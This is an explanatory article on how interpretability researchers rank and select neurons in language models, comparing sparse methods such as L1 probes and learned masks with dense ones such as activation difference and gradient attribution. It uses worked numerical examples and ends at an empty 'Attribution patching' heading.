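# Sparse and dense rankings of neurons in language models, and which better predicts the effect of ablation

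## What does it mean to say that some neurons are responsible for a behaviour?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, often try to trace a model's behaviour to a small number of its neurons. The behaviour may be a grammatical choice or a hallucination (a plausible but false statement). For example, *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons are enough to predict, well above chance, whether its answer to a factual question is a hallucination.

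Even a small language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so every claim that some of them are responsible for a behaviour rests on a procedure for ranking or selecting them. Sparse methods give all but a handful of neurons a weight of zero, while dense methods give every neuron a score. The two can select almost entirely different sets of neurons from the same data. Researchers usually check which set the output depends on by ablation, which means replacing a neuron's activity with some other value and seeing what changes.

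### The neuron

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token position separately. At every position the model keeps a vector, called the residual stream, and each block adds its output to that vector. After the last layer, the model compares the vector with a stored vector for each vocabulary token to give that token a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

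Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the output of an MLP as a sum over its hidden units:

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here x is the vector that enters the MLP. The activation of neuron i is aᵢ, which varies with the input, and its output vector is vᵢ, which stays fixed after training. In the older design, aᵢ = f(x·kᵢ), where kᵢ holds the neuron's input weights and f is a nonlinear function. Many recent models use a gated MLP instead. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives the neuron's activation in this design as f(x·gᵢ) × (x·kᵢ), where gᵢ is a second set of input weights. The sum above has the same form in both designs. The neuron's activation is the value after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection, the matrix that holds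 the output vectors.

One reason to look at the MLP's hidden activations rather than its output is that the nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, which distinguishes individual units in a way that the output vector's coordinates are not distinguished. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for sets of units that account for subject–verb agreement, and found sets about 100 times smaller when using activations than when using MLP outputs. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses "neuron" more broadly, for a single dimension of any component, including attention heads.

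The sum also makes a neuron's immediate effect easy to calculate. If e is the stored vector for some token, neuron i adds aᵢ(e·vᵢ) to that token's logit, ignoring a normalisation step. A neuron with activation 2 and e·vᵢ = 0.5 adds 1 to the logit, which multiplies the token's probability by about 2.7 relative to any token whose logit the neuron does not change. Later layers also take the residual stream as input, so the neuron's total effect can differ a good deal from this figure.

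A neuron's activation changes from token to token, so a study has to specify the token positions as well as the neurons. Gao and colleagues measure neurons on the tokens of the answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) intervenes only at the last token of the prompt, from which the model generates its answer.

### Turning a behaviour into a number

Some studies label finished responses. Gao and colleagues sampled several answers to each trivia question and labelled them by factual correctness. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter rule, sampling ten answers per question and keeping the question only if all ten matched the reference answer or none did. Such a label can cover a complicated behaviour, but we can't take its gradient because it isn't a smooth function of the activations.

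After "The parents", Arora and colleagues subtract the logit of "is" from the logit of "are". The result is positive when the model prefers the grammatical verb. This logit difference can be differentiated, and it equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A neuron that raises both logits equally has no effect on the difference, even if it strongly pushes the model towards producing a verb.

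Such a neuron would affect a token's log probability, because that depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses the log probability of the token the model ranks highest. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) measures a longer behaviour, getting stuck in repeated text, by the log probability of the token that continues the loop. This is a proxy, and the study then tests its leading candidate neurons on full generations.

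The choice of metric can change the findings. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL that replaced the outputs of several adjacent MLPs at once. The same interventions made the last token of the subject's name look considerably more important when their effect was measured by probability than when it was measured by logit difference.

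### Three meanings of "responsible"

A thermometer on the wall of a heated room predicts whether the room is warm, but it supplies no heat, and holding an ice cube against it doesn't change the room's temperature. A radiator supplies heat, but turning it off may barely change the temperature if the building has a backup heater that starts when the room cools. Turning the thermostat dial changes the temperature a great deal, even though the dial supplies no heat.

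A neuron can be linked to a behaviour in three ways, and one can hold without the others. The neuron predicts the behaviour if its activation, aᵢ, differs reliably between cases where the behaviour occurs and cases where it does not. It contributes to the output if its own term, aᵢvᵢ, raises or lowers the chosen logit, which is its direct effect. The output depends on the neuron if changing aᵢ and letting every later layer recompute changes the result, which is its total effect. Only an intervention on the running model measures the total effect exactly.

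In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) describe the difference between prediction and dependence as the difference between information that a network encodes and information that it uses. In their experiments on grammatical attributes such as tense and gender, the two kinds of information overlapped only partly. They studied dimensions of word representations, not MLP neurons.

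*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that later layers of a language model can compensate when an earlier one is removed. The researchers compared direct and total effects for whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. The total effect of removing a layer should be at least as large as its direct effect, since removal also deprives later layers of their input. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. In the cases they traced, a later attention layer increased its contribution after they ablated an earlier one. The experiment leaves open how often single neurons have a backup.

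A neuron in an early layer may act indirectly, like the thermostat dial. Shilov and colleagues found nine neurons in the first seven layers of Llama 3.1 8B whose removal makes the model continue a sentence as if a plural noun had been singular. Neurons this far from the output probably act mostly through later layers, although the researchers did not measure their direct effects.

### Rankings, selections and the two choices behind them

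A dense ranking orders all the neurons, so its first k form a top-k set for any k. A sparse selection gives only one set, and all neurons outside it score zero. To compare the two, researchers usually take the same number of neurons from the top of the dense ranking as there are in the sparse set.

The k highest-scoring neurons are not necessarily the best group of k. Two neurons with nearly identical activations can both score highly, but the second adds little once the first is in the group. Antverg and Belinkov point out that finding the best subset is NP-hard, so practical methods approximate it. The ranking also depends on whether scores keep their sign. Shilov and colleagues rank by absolute value, which puts a neuron that suppresses the predicted token next to one that promotes it. The study of repetition loops keeps the sign, which separates neurons that favour the loop from neurons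 that oppose it.

Methods for identifying the neurons responsible for a behaviour differ in two independent ways: whether they give most neurons a score of exactly zero, and whether they use labels or the model's output.

| | Label-based: how activations relate to labels on examples | Output-based: how neurons affect a number in the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| **Sparse** | L1 probe: a simple classifier with a training penalty on the sum of absolute weights, which sets many weights to zero | Learned mask: on-off gates, trained so that few neurons are selected while a target output survives or disappears |
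| **Dense** | Activation difference: mean activation when the behaviour is present minus the mean when it is absent | Gradient attribution: the activation, or a change in it, multiplied by a gradient of the output number |

Gao and colleagues used an L1 probe to find the neurons they call H-Neurons. The probe's labels describe the model's own answers, but the method is still label-based because the probe learns only from activations and labels, not from how changing a neuron would change an answer. Antverg and Belinkov rank neurons by absolute activation difference. Shilov and colleagues use gradient attribution.

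Comparing an L1 probe with a gradient score changes both choices in the table at once. If the two share almost no neurons, the L1 penalty may have kept one of several near-duplicates while the gradient score ranked another higher, or the label may correlate with activity that the output does not depend on. We cannot distinguish these explanations from the overlap alone.

Comparisons that change one choice at a time are easier to interpret. Cavus and colleagues vary sparsity by refitting their L1 probe on the same data with an L2 penalty, which acts on squared weights and spreads weight over similar neurons. Both of their rankings are based on labels. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, instead vary what the score measures. They scored single dimensions of attention-head outputs by how much each activation reveals about the label, and again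 by how far the log probability of the right answer falls when they zero that dimension. Both rankings are dense, so sparsity cannot explain why they agreed on the top dimension in only one of five models. However, the units are not MLP neurons, and each model had a single run.

### Interventions

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to 0, which removes its term from the sum. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over a set of inputs. Resampling, also called patching, replaces the activation with the neuron's activation on another input. Activation scaling multiplies the activation by a factor α. A factor of 0 is the same as zero ablation, a factor of 1 leaves the model unchanged, and a factor above 1 amplifies the neuron. Gao and colleagues used factors up to 3.

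Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average. If a neuron's activation averages 2.5 and is 2.6 on a particular prompt, zero ablation changes it by 2.6 and mean ablation by 0.1. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Yavuz found twelve such neurons in Qwen3-0.6B. Zeroing them cut the logit margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, while setting them to their average values from other capital questions made practically no difference.

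Researchers also test neurons in groups. A set is necessary if removing it changes the output, and sufficient if keeping it while removing the other neurons under test leaves the output unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. If either of two neurons can produce the output alone, as in an OR gate, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. If the output requires both, as in an AND gate, each is necessary but neither is sufficient.

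### Measures

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector's scores predict a behaviour. It is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the behaviour gets a higher score than a randomly chosen example without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A high total effect does not guarantee a high AUROC. In one of the models that Kadir and colleagues tested, a detector built on the dimension with the largest ablation effect had an AUROC of only 0.665, compared with 1.000 for a detector built on whole attention heads.

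KL divergence measures how far an intervention moves the distribution over next tokens. It is the sum of p × log(p/q) over the vocabulary, where p is a token's original probability and q is its probability after the intervention, and it is zero when nothing has changed. If a model were certain of one token and an intervention cut that token's probability to 0.7%, the divergence would be about 5 in natural logarithms. Shilov and colleagues report a median divergence of 4.99 after they remove six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". When they keep those six, along with four neurons that influence a large share of prompts, and remove all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers, the median is 0.053.

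Two further measures compare lists of neurons. The Jaccard overlap of two sets is the number of neurons they share divided by the number of distinct neurons in the two combined. Two sets of ten that share five therefore have an overlap of 5/15, or one third, not one half. Spearman correlation compares the positions of neurons in two complete rankings, and ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Because it includes every neuron, two rankings can correlate well and still disagree about the top ten.

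The overlap between two sets of neurons should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If two methods each picked k neurons at random from D, each neuron in one set would have a k/D chance of being in the other, so the sets would share k²/D neurons on average. For the sets of 100 out of 768 that Antverg and Belinkov compare, that is about 13. Gemma 3 4B, one of the models in the study by Cavus and colleagues, has 348,160 neurons (34 layers of 10,240), so two random sets of ten would share about 0.0003 neurons on average. A single shared neuron would be about 3,500 times the chance level, even though nine of the ten differ. D should include only the neurons that both methods could have picked. If both searched the same single layer of Gemma 3 4B, the expected overlap would rise to about 0.01 neurons.

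## How do sparse methods pick out a few neurons?

Sparse methods limit how many neurons they use. L1-penalised logistic regression penalises the size of each weight, a k-sparse probe is limited to k neurons, and a learned mask is penalised for each neuron it selects. A weight of zero therefore means something different in each method. The first two methods are probes fitted to labels, while masks are fitted to the model's output.

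### L1-penalised logistic regression

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of activations into a probability. Let aᵢ(t) be the activation of neuron i on example t, and let the label y(t) be 1 if the example shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The probe's prediction is

p(t) = σ(b + Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ(t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of neuron i and b is a constant. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, give the training loss, which in this notation is

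L = −Σₜ log P(correct label of example t) + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

The first term is small when the probe gives the correct labels a high probability. The second is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. Each neuron's score is the absolute value of its weight, |wᵢ|.

The penalty produces exact zeros because its slope does not fade as a weight approaches zero. Take a simplified problem with one weight, whose best value without a penalty would be z, and minimise

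½(w − z)² + λ|w|

For positive w the slope is w − z + λ, which is zero at w = z − λ. That solution is only valid if z is larger than λ. Negative values work the same way in mirror image. If z lies between −λ and λ, the cost rises in both directions from zero, so the minimum is at exactly w = 0. The solution is therefore

w = sign(z) × max(|z| − λ, 0)

Statisticians call this soft-thresholding. With λ = 0.5, a weight of 2 shrinks to 1.5 and a weight of 0.3 becomes 0. An L2 penalty of λw² would instead give w = z/(1 + 2λ), which turns 2 into 1 and 0.3 into 0.15. The slope of the squared penalty approaches zero as the weight does, so small weights shrink but don't reach zero.

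A full probe has no such formula, because every weight affects the same predictions. A common algorithm alternates between taking a small step that reduces the prediction loss and soft-thresholding all the weights. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) gives the conditions that the final weights satisfy for a broad class of losses, including the logistic one. Let gᵢ = Σₜ aᵢ(t)(y(t) − p(t)), which measures how closely neuron i's activation follows the probe's remaining errors. At the final weights, |gᵢ| equals λ for every neuron with a non-zero weight and is at most λ for the rest.

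These conditions also show how λ controls the number of neurons with nonzero weights. When λ is very large, all the weights are zero and the probe predicts the same base rate for every example. Then gᵢ equals neuron i's activation difference multiplied by n₁n₀/n, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of examples with and without the behaviour and n is their total. With 50 examples of each kind and a largest activation difference of 0.8, no neuron gets a weight until λ falls below 20. The first neuron to get one is at the top of the dense ranking by activation difference, provided that both methods scale the activations in the same way. Scaling matters because a neuron with large activations needs only a small weight, which adds little to the penalty. After the first neuron, the two methods can choose differently, because the L1 probe adds neurons based on the errors that remain.

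More neurons enter the probe as λ falls, but a neuron can also drop out if its weight reaches zero. Tibshirani's algorithm for linear regression, which follows the solution as λ decreases, has to check for this. The neurons selected at a higher λ are therefore not always a subset of those selected at a lower one. Researchers usually choose λ by testing the probe on held-out examples.

Neurons often far outnumber labelled examples, so without a penalty, many different sets of weights would fit the labels equally well. In linear regression, some neuron would have a positive weight in one solution and a negative weight in another. Tibshirani shows that the L1 solution is unique with probability one if the activations come from a continuous distribution, and that it has at most as many non-zero weights as there are examples. A probe trained on 1,000 answers from Gemma 3 4B could keep at most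 1,000 of the model's 348,160 neurons, or less than 0.3%. The fraction of neurons a probe keeps can therefore be very small because of the size of the dataset as well as the organisation of the model.

The solution may not be unique when the inputs are discrete or processed. In an example from Tibshirani with five observations and ten variables, two algorithms run with the same λ gave the fourth variable different weights, 0.497 and zero. The guarantee of uniqueness also doesn't cover activations that are exactly zero on many inputs, as in models with the ReLU nonlinearity. Even when the solution is unique, a slightly different sample may produce a different set of neurons.

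An L1 probe gives a neuron zero weight when including it would not reduce the remaining errors by enough to offset the added penalty. The neuron may carry no information about the label, or too little for the chosen λ, or it may be redundant. Suppose that neuron B's activation is always 0.9 times neuron A's. The two predict the label equally well, but B needs a larger weight, so the probe gives all the weight to A. B gets zero weight only because it is redundant given A. Fan and colleagues describe a compromise for such correlated neurons, the elastic net, which adds an L2 penalty to the L1 penalty so that related neurons can share the weight.

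### k-sparse probes

A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained such probes on each layer of seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to predict more than 100 properties of text, such as whether a passage is in French or whether a file contains Python code. A layer of the largest model has 16,384 neurons, which form about 10²⁹ sets of eight, too many to try them all.

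The simplest solution is to score the neurons one by one, keep the top k and fit a new logistic regression to those k alone. Gurnee and colleagues tried several scores:

- the activation difference
- the F-statistic, which compares the variation between the classes with the variation within them
- mutual information, which measures how much the activation reduces uncertainty about the label
- the absolute weight in a logistic regression with an L1 penalty

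The first three methods score each neuron separately. The L1 weight comes from a probe trained on the neurons together, although the researchers use it here to rank the neurons and keep the top k.

They also proposed two methods that choose neurons jointly. Adaptive thresholding starts with a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains on them and repeats with a smaller k each time. It is useful for getting results for many values of k. Optimal sparse probing searches directly for the best set of k neurons by training a support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, with a hard limit on the number of non-zero weights. The search uses cutting planes, which are constraints that progressively tighten a bound on how good any remaining set could be. Once the best set found so far reaches the bound, no other set can do better on the training objective.

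That proof covers only the neurons included in the search. Before training any probe, the researchers ranked each layer's neurons by activation difference, a dense score, and kept the top 1,024. For optimal sparse probing, they searched only the top 50, which leaves about 537 million possible sets of eight, and they stopped each search after 60 seconds.

The filter can remove a neuron that is useful only in combination with another. Suppose neuron A's activation is a signal plus some noise, and neuron B's is the same noise without the signal. B has the same mean in both classes, so it would rank near the bottom by activation difference. Yet subtracting B from A recovers the signal exactly. A joint search over all neurons could find the pair, but a search over 50 candidates picked by activation difference would probably miss it.

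In the main comparison, k ranged from 1 to 8. The table shows some of the results as F1 scores on held-out text. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that have the property) and recall (the share of examples with the property that the probe flags). The scores are averages over models and properties, using the best layer in each case.

| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Run time (seconds) |
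|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Activation difference | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 logistic regression | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

L1 regression was the weakest of the non-random methods at k = 1 and the best at k = 8. This is probably because it gives its largest weight to a neuron that works well alongside many others, which may not be the best neuron to use alone. When choosing eight neurons, avoiding redundancy matters more. Optimal sparse probing did slightly worse than L1 regression at k = 8 despite its guarantee, but it had fewer candidates and often ran out of time at larger k.

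The differences are small given the large gap in run time. Gurnee and colleagues recommend activation difference when speed matters most, and suggest using fast scores to find candidates and an optimal method to refine them. The comparison measures how well the selected neurons predict, not whether the methods select the same ones, so two sets could have the same F1 score and no neurons in common.

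A k-sparse probe assumes sparsity, since k fixes the number of zero weights in advance. The evidence about the model comes from how the probe's performance changes with k. For some properties, a single neuron does nearly as well as a larger set. Sparse probes did poorly at detecting whether a factual statement was true or false, and performance kept improving until about k = 1,024, where accuracy reached 90% in the best layer. The researchers suspect that even this probe detected something like how unexpected a completion was, rather than whether it was false.

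A neuron outside the selected set may still be a good predictor. In early layers of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, Gurnee and colleagues tested single neurons on compound words such as "social security". One to five neurons usually stood out, but all of the top 50 had high F1 scores. A probe with k = 5 would give 45 of those neurons a weight of zero.

### Learned masks

Training a learned mask changes only its gates, while the model's weights stay fixed. In one common form, a gate zᵢ multiplies the activation of neuron i, so zᵢ = 1 leaves the neuron unchanged and zᵢ = 0 ablates it. The ideal penalty would count the selected neurons (an L0 penalty). But this count changes in jumps, and a gate that can only be on or off has no useful gradient.

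Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, solved this problem with the Hard Concrete gate, which is random during training and can take values between 0 and 1. Each neuron has one trainable number, log α, which controls how likely its gate is to be open. A training step sets the gate as follows:

1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculate s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/β). The constant β, called the temperature, controls how strongly the values cluster near 0 and 1.
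2. Stretch the result to a slightly wider range, for example from −0.1 to 1.1, by calculating 1.2s − 0.1.
3. Clip anything below 0 to exactly 0 and anything above 1 to exactly 1.

With log α = 0 and β = 0.5, about 23% of draws close the gate completely and another 23% open it completely. The rest leave it partly open, and the gradient reaches log α through these draws.

The sparsity term adds up the probabilities that the gates are not zero. If γ and ζ are the lower and upper ends of the stretched range, this probability is

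P(zᵢ ≠ 0) = σ(log αᵢ − β log(−γ/ζ))

which is about 0.77 for the settings above. Unlike the L1 penalty, this term does not shrink the values that remain, because an open gate costs the same however much its neuron contributes. After training, the random part drops out and the gate becomes min(1, max(0, 1.2σ(log αᵢ) − 0.1)). It is fully closed when log αᵢ is below about −2.4 and fully open when it is above 2.4. Values in between leave a partial gate, which a study has to round or rank.

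Louizos and colleagues wanted to make networks smaller, so they trained the gates and the network's weights together. When researchers use the gates to locate a behaviour, they also have to choose an output to preserve or remove. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) adapted Hard Concrete pruning to look for the MLP neurons behind a single memorised passage. Training closes as many gates as possible while the model still reproduces the passage.

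In *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained gates in two GPT-Neo models to make private details such as names and email addresses less likely, while a second loss preserved the models' predictions on ordinary text. The penalty applies to closed gates, so a gate value of 0 marks a selected neuron. As they weakened the penalty, the share of neurons selected rose from almost none to 3.5%, at which point the model could barely predict the private tokens. Accuracy on general text began to fall once the share passed 2%, so the number of "privacy neurons" depends on how much of that accuracy the researchers are willing to lose.

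An earlier mask method learns which neurons to change and what values to give them, rather than setting them to zero, because zero may not correspond to switching a function off. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) applied it to an LSTM language model (an older design that processes text one token at a time) with 1,300 hidden units. They trained the method to shift probability from one verb form to another, such as from "admires" to "admire", while limiting the number of changed units. A KL divergence term discourages changes to the predictions at other positions.

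Masks can account for neurons acting together because all the gates vary at once. If either of two neurons can produce an output alone, ablating them one at a time shows no effect. During mask training, some random draws close the first neuron's gate, and in those draws the second neuron makes a difference. Shilov and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in the six neurons that favour vowel-initial words after "an". Removing any one of them does almost no damage, but removing several at once starts to disrupt the prediction. Testing every combination directly would be impractical even in De Cao and colleagues' small network, which has about 120 billion sets of four units.

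The neurons a mask selects depend on whether it is meant to preserve an output or remove it. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the output, a preserving mask needs only one of them, while a removing mask must select both. If the output requires both neurons, the preserving mask needs both and the removing mask needs only one. A zero in a preserving mask can therefore mean that another neuron has the same effect on the output, much as a zero in an L1 probe can mean that another neuron carries the same information about the label.

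Training also doesn't guarantee the smallest or best set. De Cao and colleagues repeated one search 25 times and list six units that it selected. Three appeared in every run, and the others in 32%, 44% and 56% of runs. A single run could easily have missed the unit at 44%, which an earlier study had already linked to grammatical number.

Masks also take more computation to train than probes. For an L1 probe, researchers can run the model once on each example, save the activations and reuse them to try different penalties. Every step of mask training needs a forward and a backward pass through the model, and each new penalty requires another training run. De Cao and colleagues' method took half an hour on their small network, compared with 3.6 to 5.2 hours for REINFORCE, which estimates gradients from random on-off trials. A study of many behaviours may need a separate mask for each one.

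A sparse method can narrow its search by starting from a dense score. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt et al., 2026) looks for small sets of units that make a model perform a task, such as translating a word into French, without examples in the prompt. The units are single dimensions of attention-head outputs, not MLP neurons. The method scores each unit by multiplying its activation difference by a gradient, and starts with the n highest-scoring units. It then repeatedly adjusts which units to include, up to n, and how strongly to change each one.

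The adjustment matters because the initial scores treat each unit separately and assume its effect is proportional to the size of the change. In Llama 3.2 3B, some of the 16 units with the highest scores for the French task lowered the logit of the correct word. For pairs of units in different layers, changing the two by different amounts produced the strongest combined effect.

A mask can also be used as a ranking. Chang and colleagues score neurons by their trained gates and take the top k% in each layer, to compare masks with other methods with the same number of neurons selected. The cut-off then determines how many neurons are selected, and the fixed quota per layer can include a neuron with a nearly closed gate in one layer while excluding one with an open gate in another.

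## How do dense methods score every neuron?

A dense method applies the same formula to every neuron, so it doesn't search for a good set of neurons. The first two methods below are label-based, and the rest are output-based.

### Activation difference

The simplest label-based score is the difference between a neuron's average activations in two groups of examples:

dᵢ = μᵢ₁ − μᵢ₀

Here μᵢ₁ is neuron i's mean activation over examples with the behaviour, and μᵢ₀ is its mean over examples without it. Antverg and Belinkov rank neurons by |dᵢ| and call the method Probeless because it doesn't train a probe. For an attribute with more than two values, such as part of speech, they add up the absolute differences between the means for every pair of values. Fan and colleagues keep the sign, so a neuron that is much less active when the concept is present ranks at the bottom instead of near the top.

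The procedure takes one forward pass per labelled answer, however many neurons the model has, followed by averaging and sorting. Each score depends on only one neuron, so ten near-copies of a neuron get nearly identical scores.

The difference in means doesn't account for how much a neuron varies within each group. For example, one neuron might average 5.0 with the behaviour and 4.5 without it, but typically vary by 3 within each group. Another might average 0.3 with the behaviour and 0.1 without it, and vary by only 0.05. The second neuron separates the groups almost perfectly, but it scores lower, at 0.2 compared with 0.5. The score also can't detect a pattern that leaves the averages equal. If a neuron is strongly positive on half of the hallucinated answers, equally negative on the other half and near zero on correct answers, its difference in means is close to zero.

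Dividing by the standard deviation corrects for the variation within groups:

zᵢ = (μᵢ₁ − μᵢ₀) / sᵢ

where sᵢ is the standard deviation within the groups, pooled across both. Statisticians call this Cohen's d. The noisy neuron now scores about 0.17 and the reliable one scores 4. With two groups, ranking by |zᵢ| gives the same order as the F-statistic, which equals zᵢ² multiplied by n₁n₀/n. The F-statistic did no better than the raw difference in the comparison by Gurnee and colleagues, so the correction doesn't always matter for prediction.

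Dividing by the standard deviation can also give nearly silent neurons high scores. A neuron that averages 0.002 in one group and 0.001 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.0002, scores 5 and outranks both neurons above. It may predict the label very well while adding almost nothing to the residual stream. A neuron that never activates has a standard deviation of zero, so researchers have to leave it out or add a small constant to the denominator.

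### Weights of an L2 probe

An L2 probe is the logistic regression described earlier, with λ Σᵢ wᵢ² in place of the L1 penalty. Fan and colleagues again score each neuron by |wᵢ|. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives

wᵢ = gᵢ / 2λ

where gᵢ again measures how closely neuron i's activation follows the probe's remaining errors. A weight is zero only if gᵢ is exactly zero, which almost never happens, so the probe ranks every neuron.

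When λ is very large, gᵢ is proportional to the activation difference, as in the L1 case, so the L2 probe and activation difference rank neurons in the same order. As λ falls, the two rankings diverge, because each neuron's weight then depends on what the other neurons already predict.

The squared penalty spreads weight over similar neurons, which can make each of them look unimportant. A weight of 1 on a single neuron adds a penalty of λ, while weights of 0.1 on ten identical neurons give the same prediction and add only λ/10. Each of the ten then gets a tenth of the score the single neuron would have had, and all of them can rank below a neuron that predicts the label less well but has no copies.

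A neuron can have a large weight even if its own activation doesn't differ between the groups. In the earlier example, the neuron that carries only noise has an activation difference of zero, but the probe gives it a large negative weight to cancel the noise in the other neuron. As with an L1 probe, the scale of the activations also affects the weights, so researchers usually standardise the activations first.

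The probe uses the same saved activations as activation difference, but it also has to be fitted, which takes seconds or minutes on most datasets. Fan and colleagues compared rankings in BERT, an older language model, though they ranked dimensions of word representations rather than MLP neurons. They trained new classifiers to recognise parts of speech from the top 30 dimensions of each ranking. Average accuracy was 0.95 with the L2 ranking, 0.92 with activation difference and 0.81 with random dimensions. They point out that this test favours rankings that come from a classifier similar to the one used in the test.

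### Activation magnitude

Activation magnitude requires neither labels nor a choice of output. The score is either |aᵢ| or |aᵢ|‖vᵢ‖, where aᵢ is the neuron's activation and vᵢ is its output vector. Neuron i adds aᵢvᵢ to the residual stream, so the second score is the length of what it adds. Shilov and colleagues tested both scores and the absolute value of the standardised activation. All three take a single forward pass per prompt.

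These scores measure how much a neuron writes but ignore the direction. A neuron that adds a long vector perpendicular to the difference between the stored vectors for "are" and "is" has no direct effect on the choice between the two verbs, while a neuron that adds a much shorter vector along that difference does. At a given token position, activation magnitude also gives the same ranking for every output we might explain. It counts as an output-based score only in the weak sense that it puts an upper limit on how large a direct effect could be.

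### Exact ablation

The gradient methods approximate the total effect of changing one neuron. Let M be the chosen output number, and let M(aᵢ = b) be its value when we set neuron i to b and let later layers recompute. The effect of zero ablation is

Δᵢ = M − M(aᵢ = 0)

A positive value means the neuron was raising M. Ranking by |Δᵢ| needs one ordinary forward pass plus one more for each neuron. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons (32 layers of 14,336), so a full ranking at a single token position takes about that many passes per prompt. At 100 passes per second, one prompt would take about 76 minutes, and a hundred prompts would take more than five days.

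The computation required grows further if we treat a neuron at each token position as a separate unit. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion such units for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model.

Even this compute-intensive ranking covers only single-neuron changes, so neurons that can substitute for each other can all have an exact effect of zero. A gradient method that estimated Δᵢ perfectly would still miss this redundancy. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that a complete account would require testing every subset of neurons, which takes 2ⁿ forward passes for n neurons.

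### Activation times gradient

The gradient ∂M/∂aᵢ is the rate at which M changes as we nudge neuron i's activation, including all the effects that pass through later layers. If we extend that rate in a straight line from the current activation down to zero, we get

M(aᵢ = 0) ≈ M − aᵢ × ∂M/∂aᵢ

and therefore

Δᵢ ≈ aᵢ × ∂M/∂aᵢ

The score is activation times gradient, a first-order estimate because it uses the slope of M but not its curvature. For example, a neuron with activation 2 and gradient 0.3 scores 0.6, so ablating it should lower M by about 0.6. One forward pass gives all the activations and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so scoring every neuron takes two passes instead of hundreds of thousands.

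The estimate is exact if M is a straight-line function of aᵢ between zero and the current activation. Otherwise, its error is ½aᵢ² times the curvature of M at some point in between. With the same curvature, doubling the activation quadruples the error, so estimates for strongly active neurons are especially prone to large errors. Measuring the activation after the neuron's nonlinearity helps. Kramár and colleagues note that this doesn't change the result of an exact intervention but makes M more nearly linear in the activation, because the nonlinearity no longer lies between the activation and M.

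They describe two ways a gradient estimate can be far too small. One is saturation, where M is nearly flat at the current activation but changes steeply further away. The other is cancellation between a neuron's direct effect and its effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

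Kramár and colleagues reduce cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averaging the absolute estimates. This disrupts cancellations that depend on a particular layer. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt about which country Barcelona is in, the method greatly raised the ranks of the most important neurons that the ordinary estimate had placed too low. Averaging over many prompts also helps, since the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

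Underestimates do more harm than overestimates if researchers check the top of the ranking by exact intervention. The check corrects estimates that are too large, but a neuron whose effect is wrongly estimated to be near zero ranks too low to be tested. Kramár and colleagues address this by intervening on random subsets of the remaining units, which gives a statistical upper limit on the effects they may have missed.

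### Attribution patching

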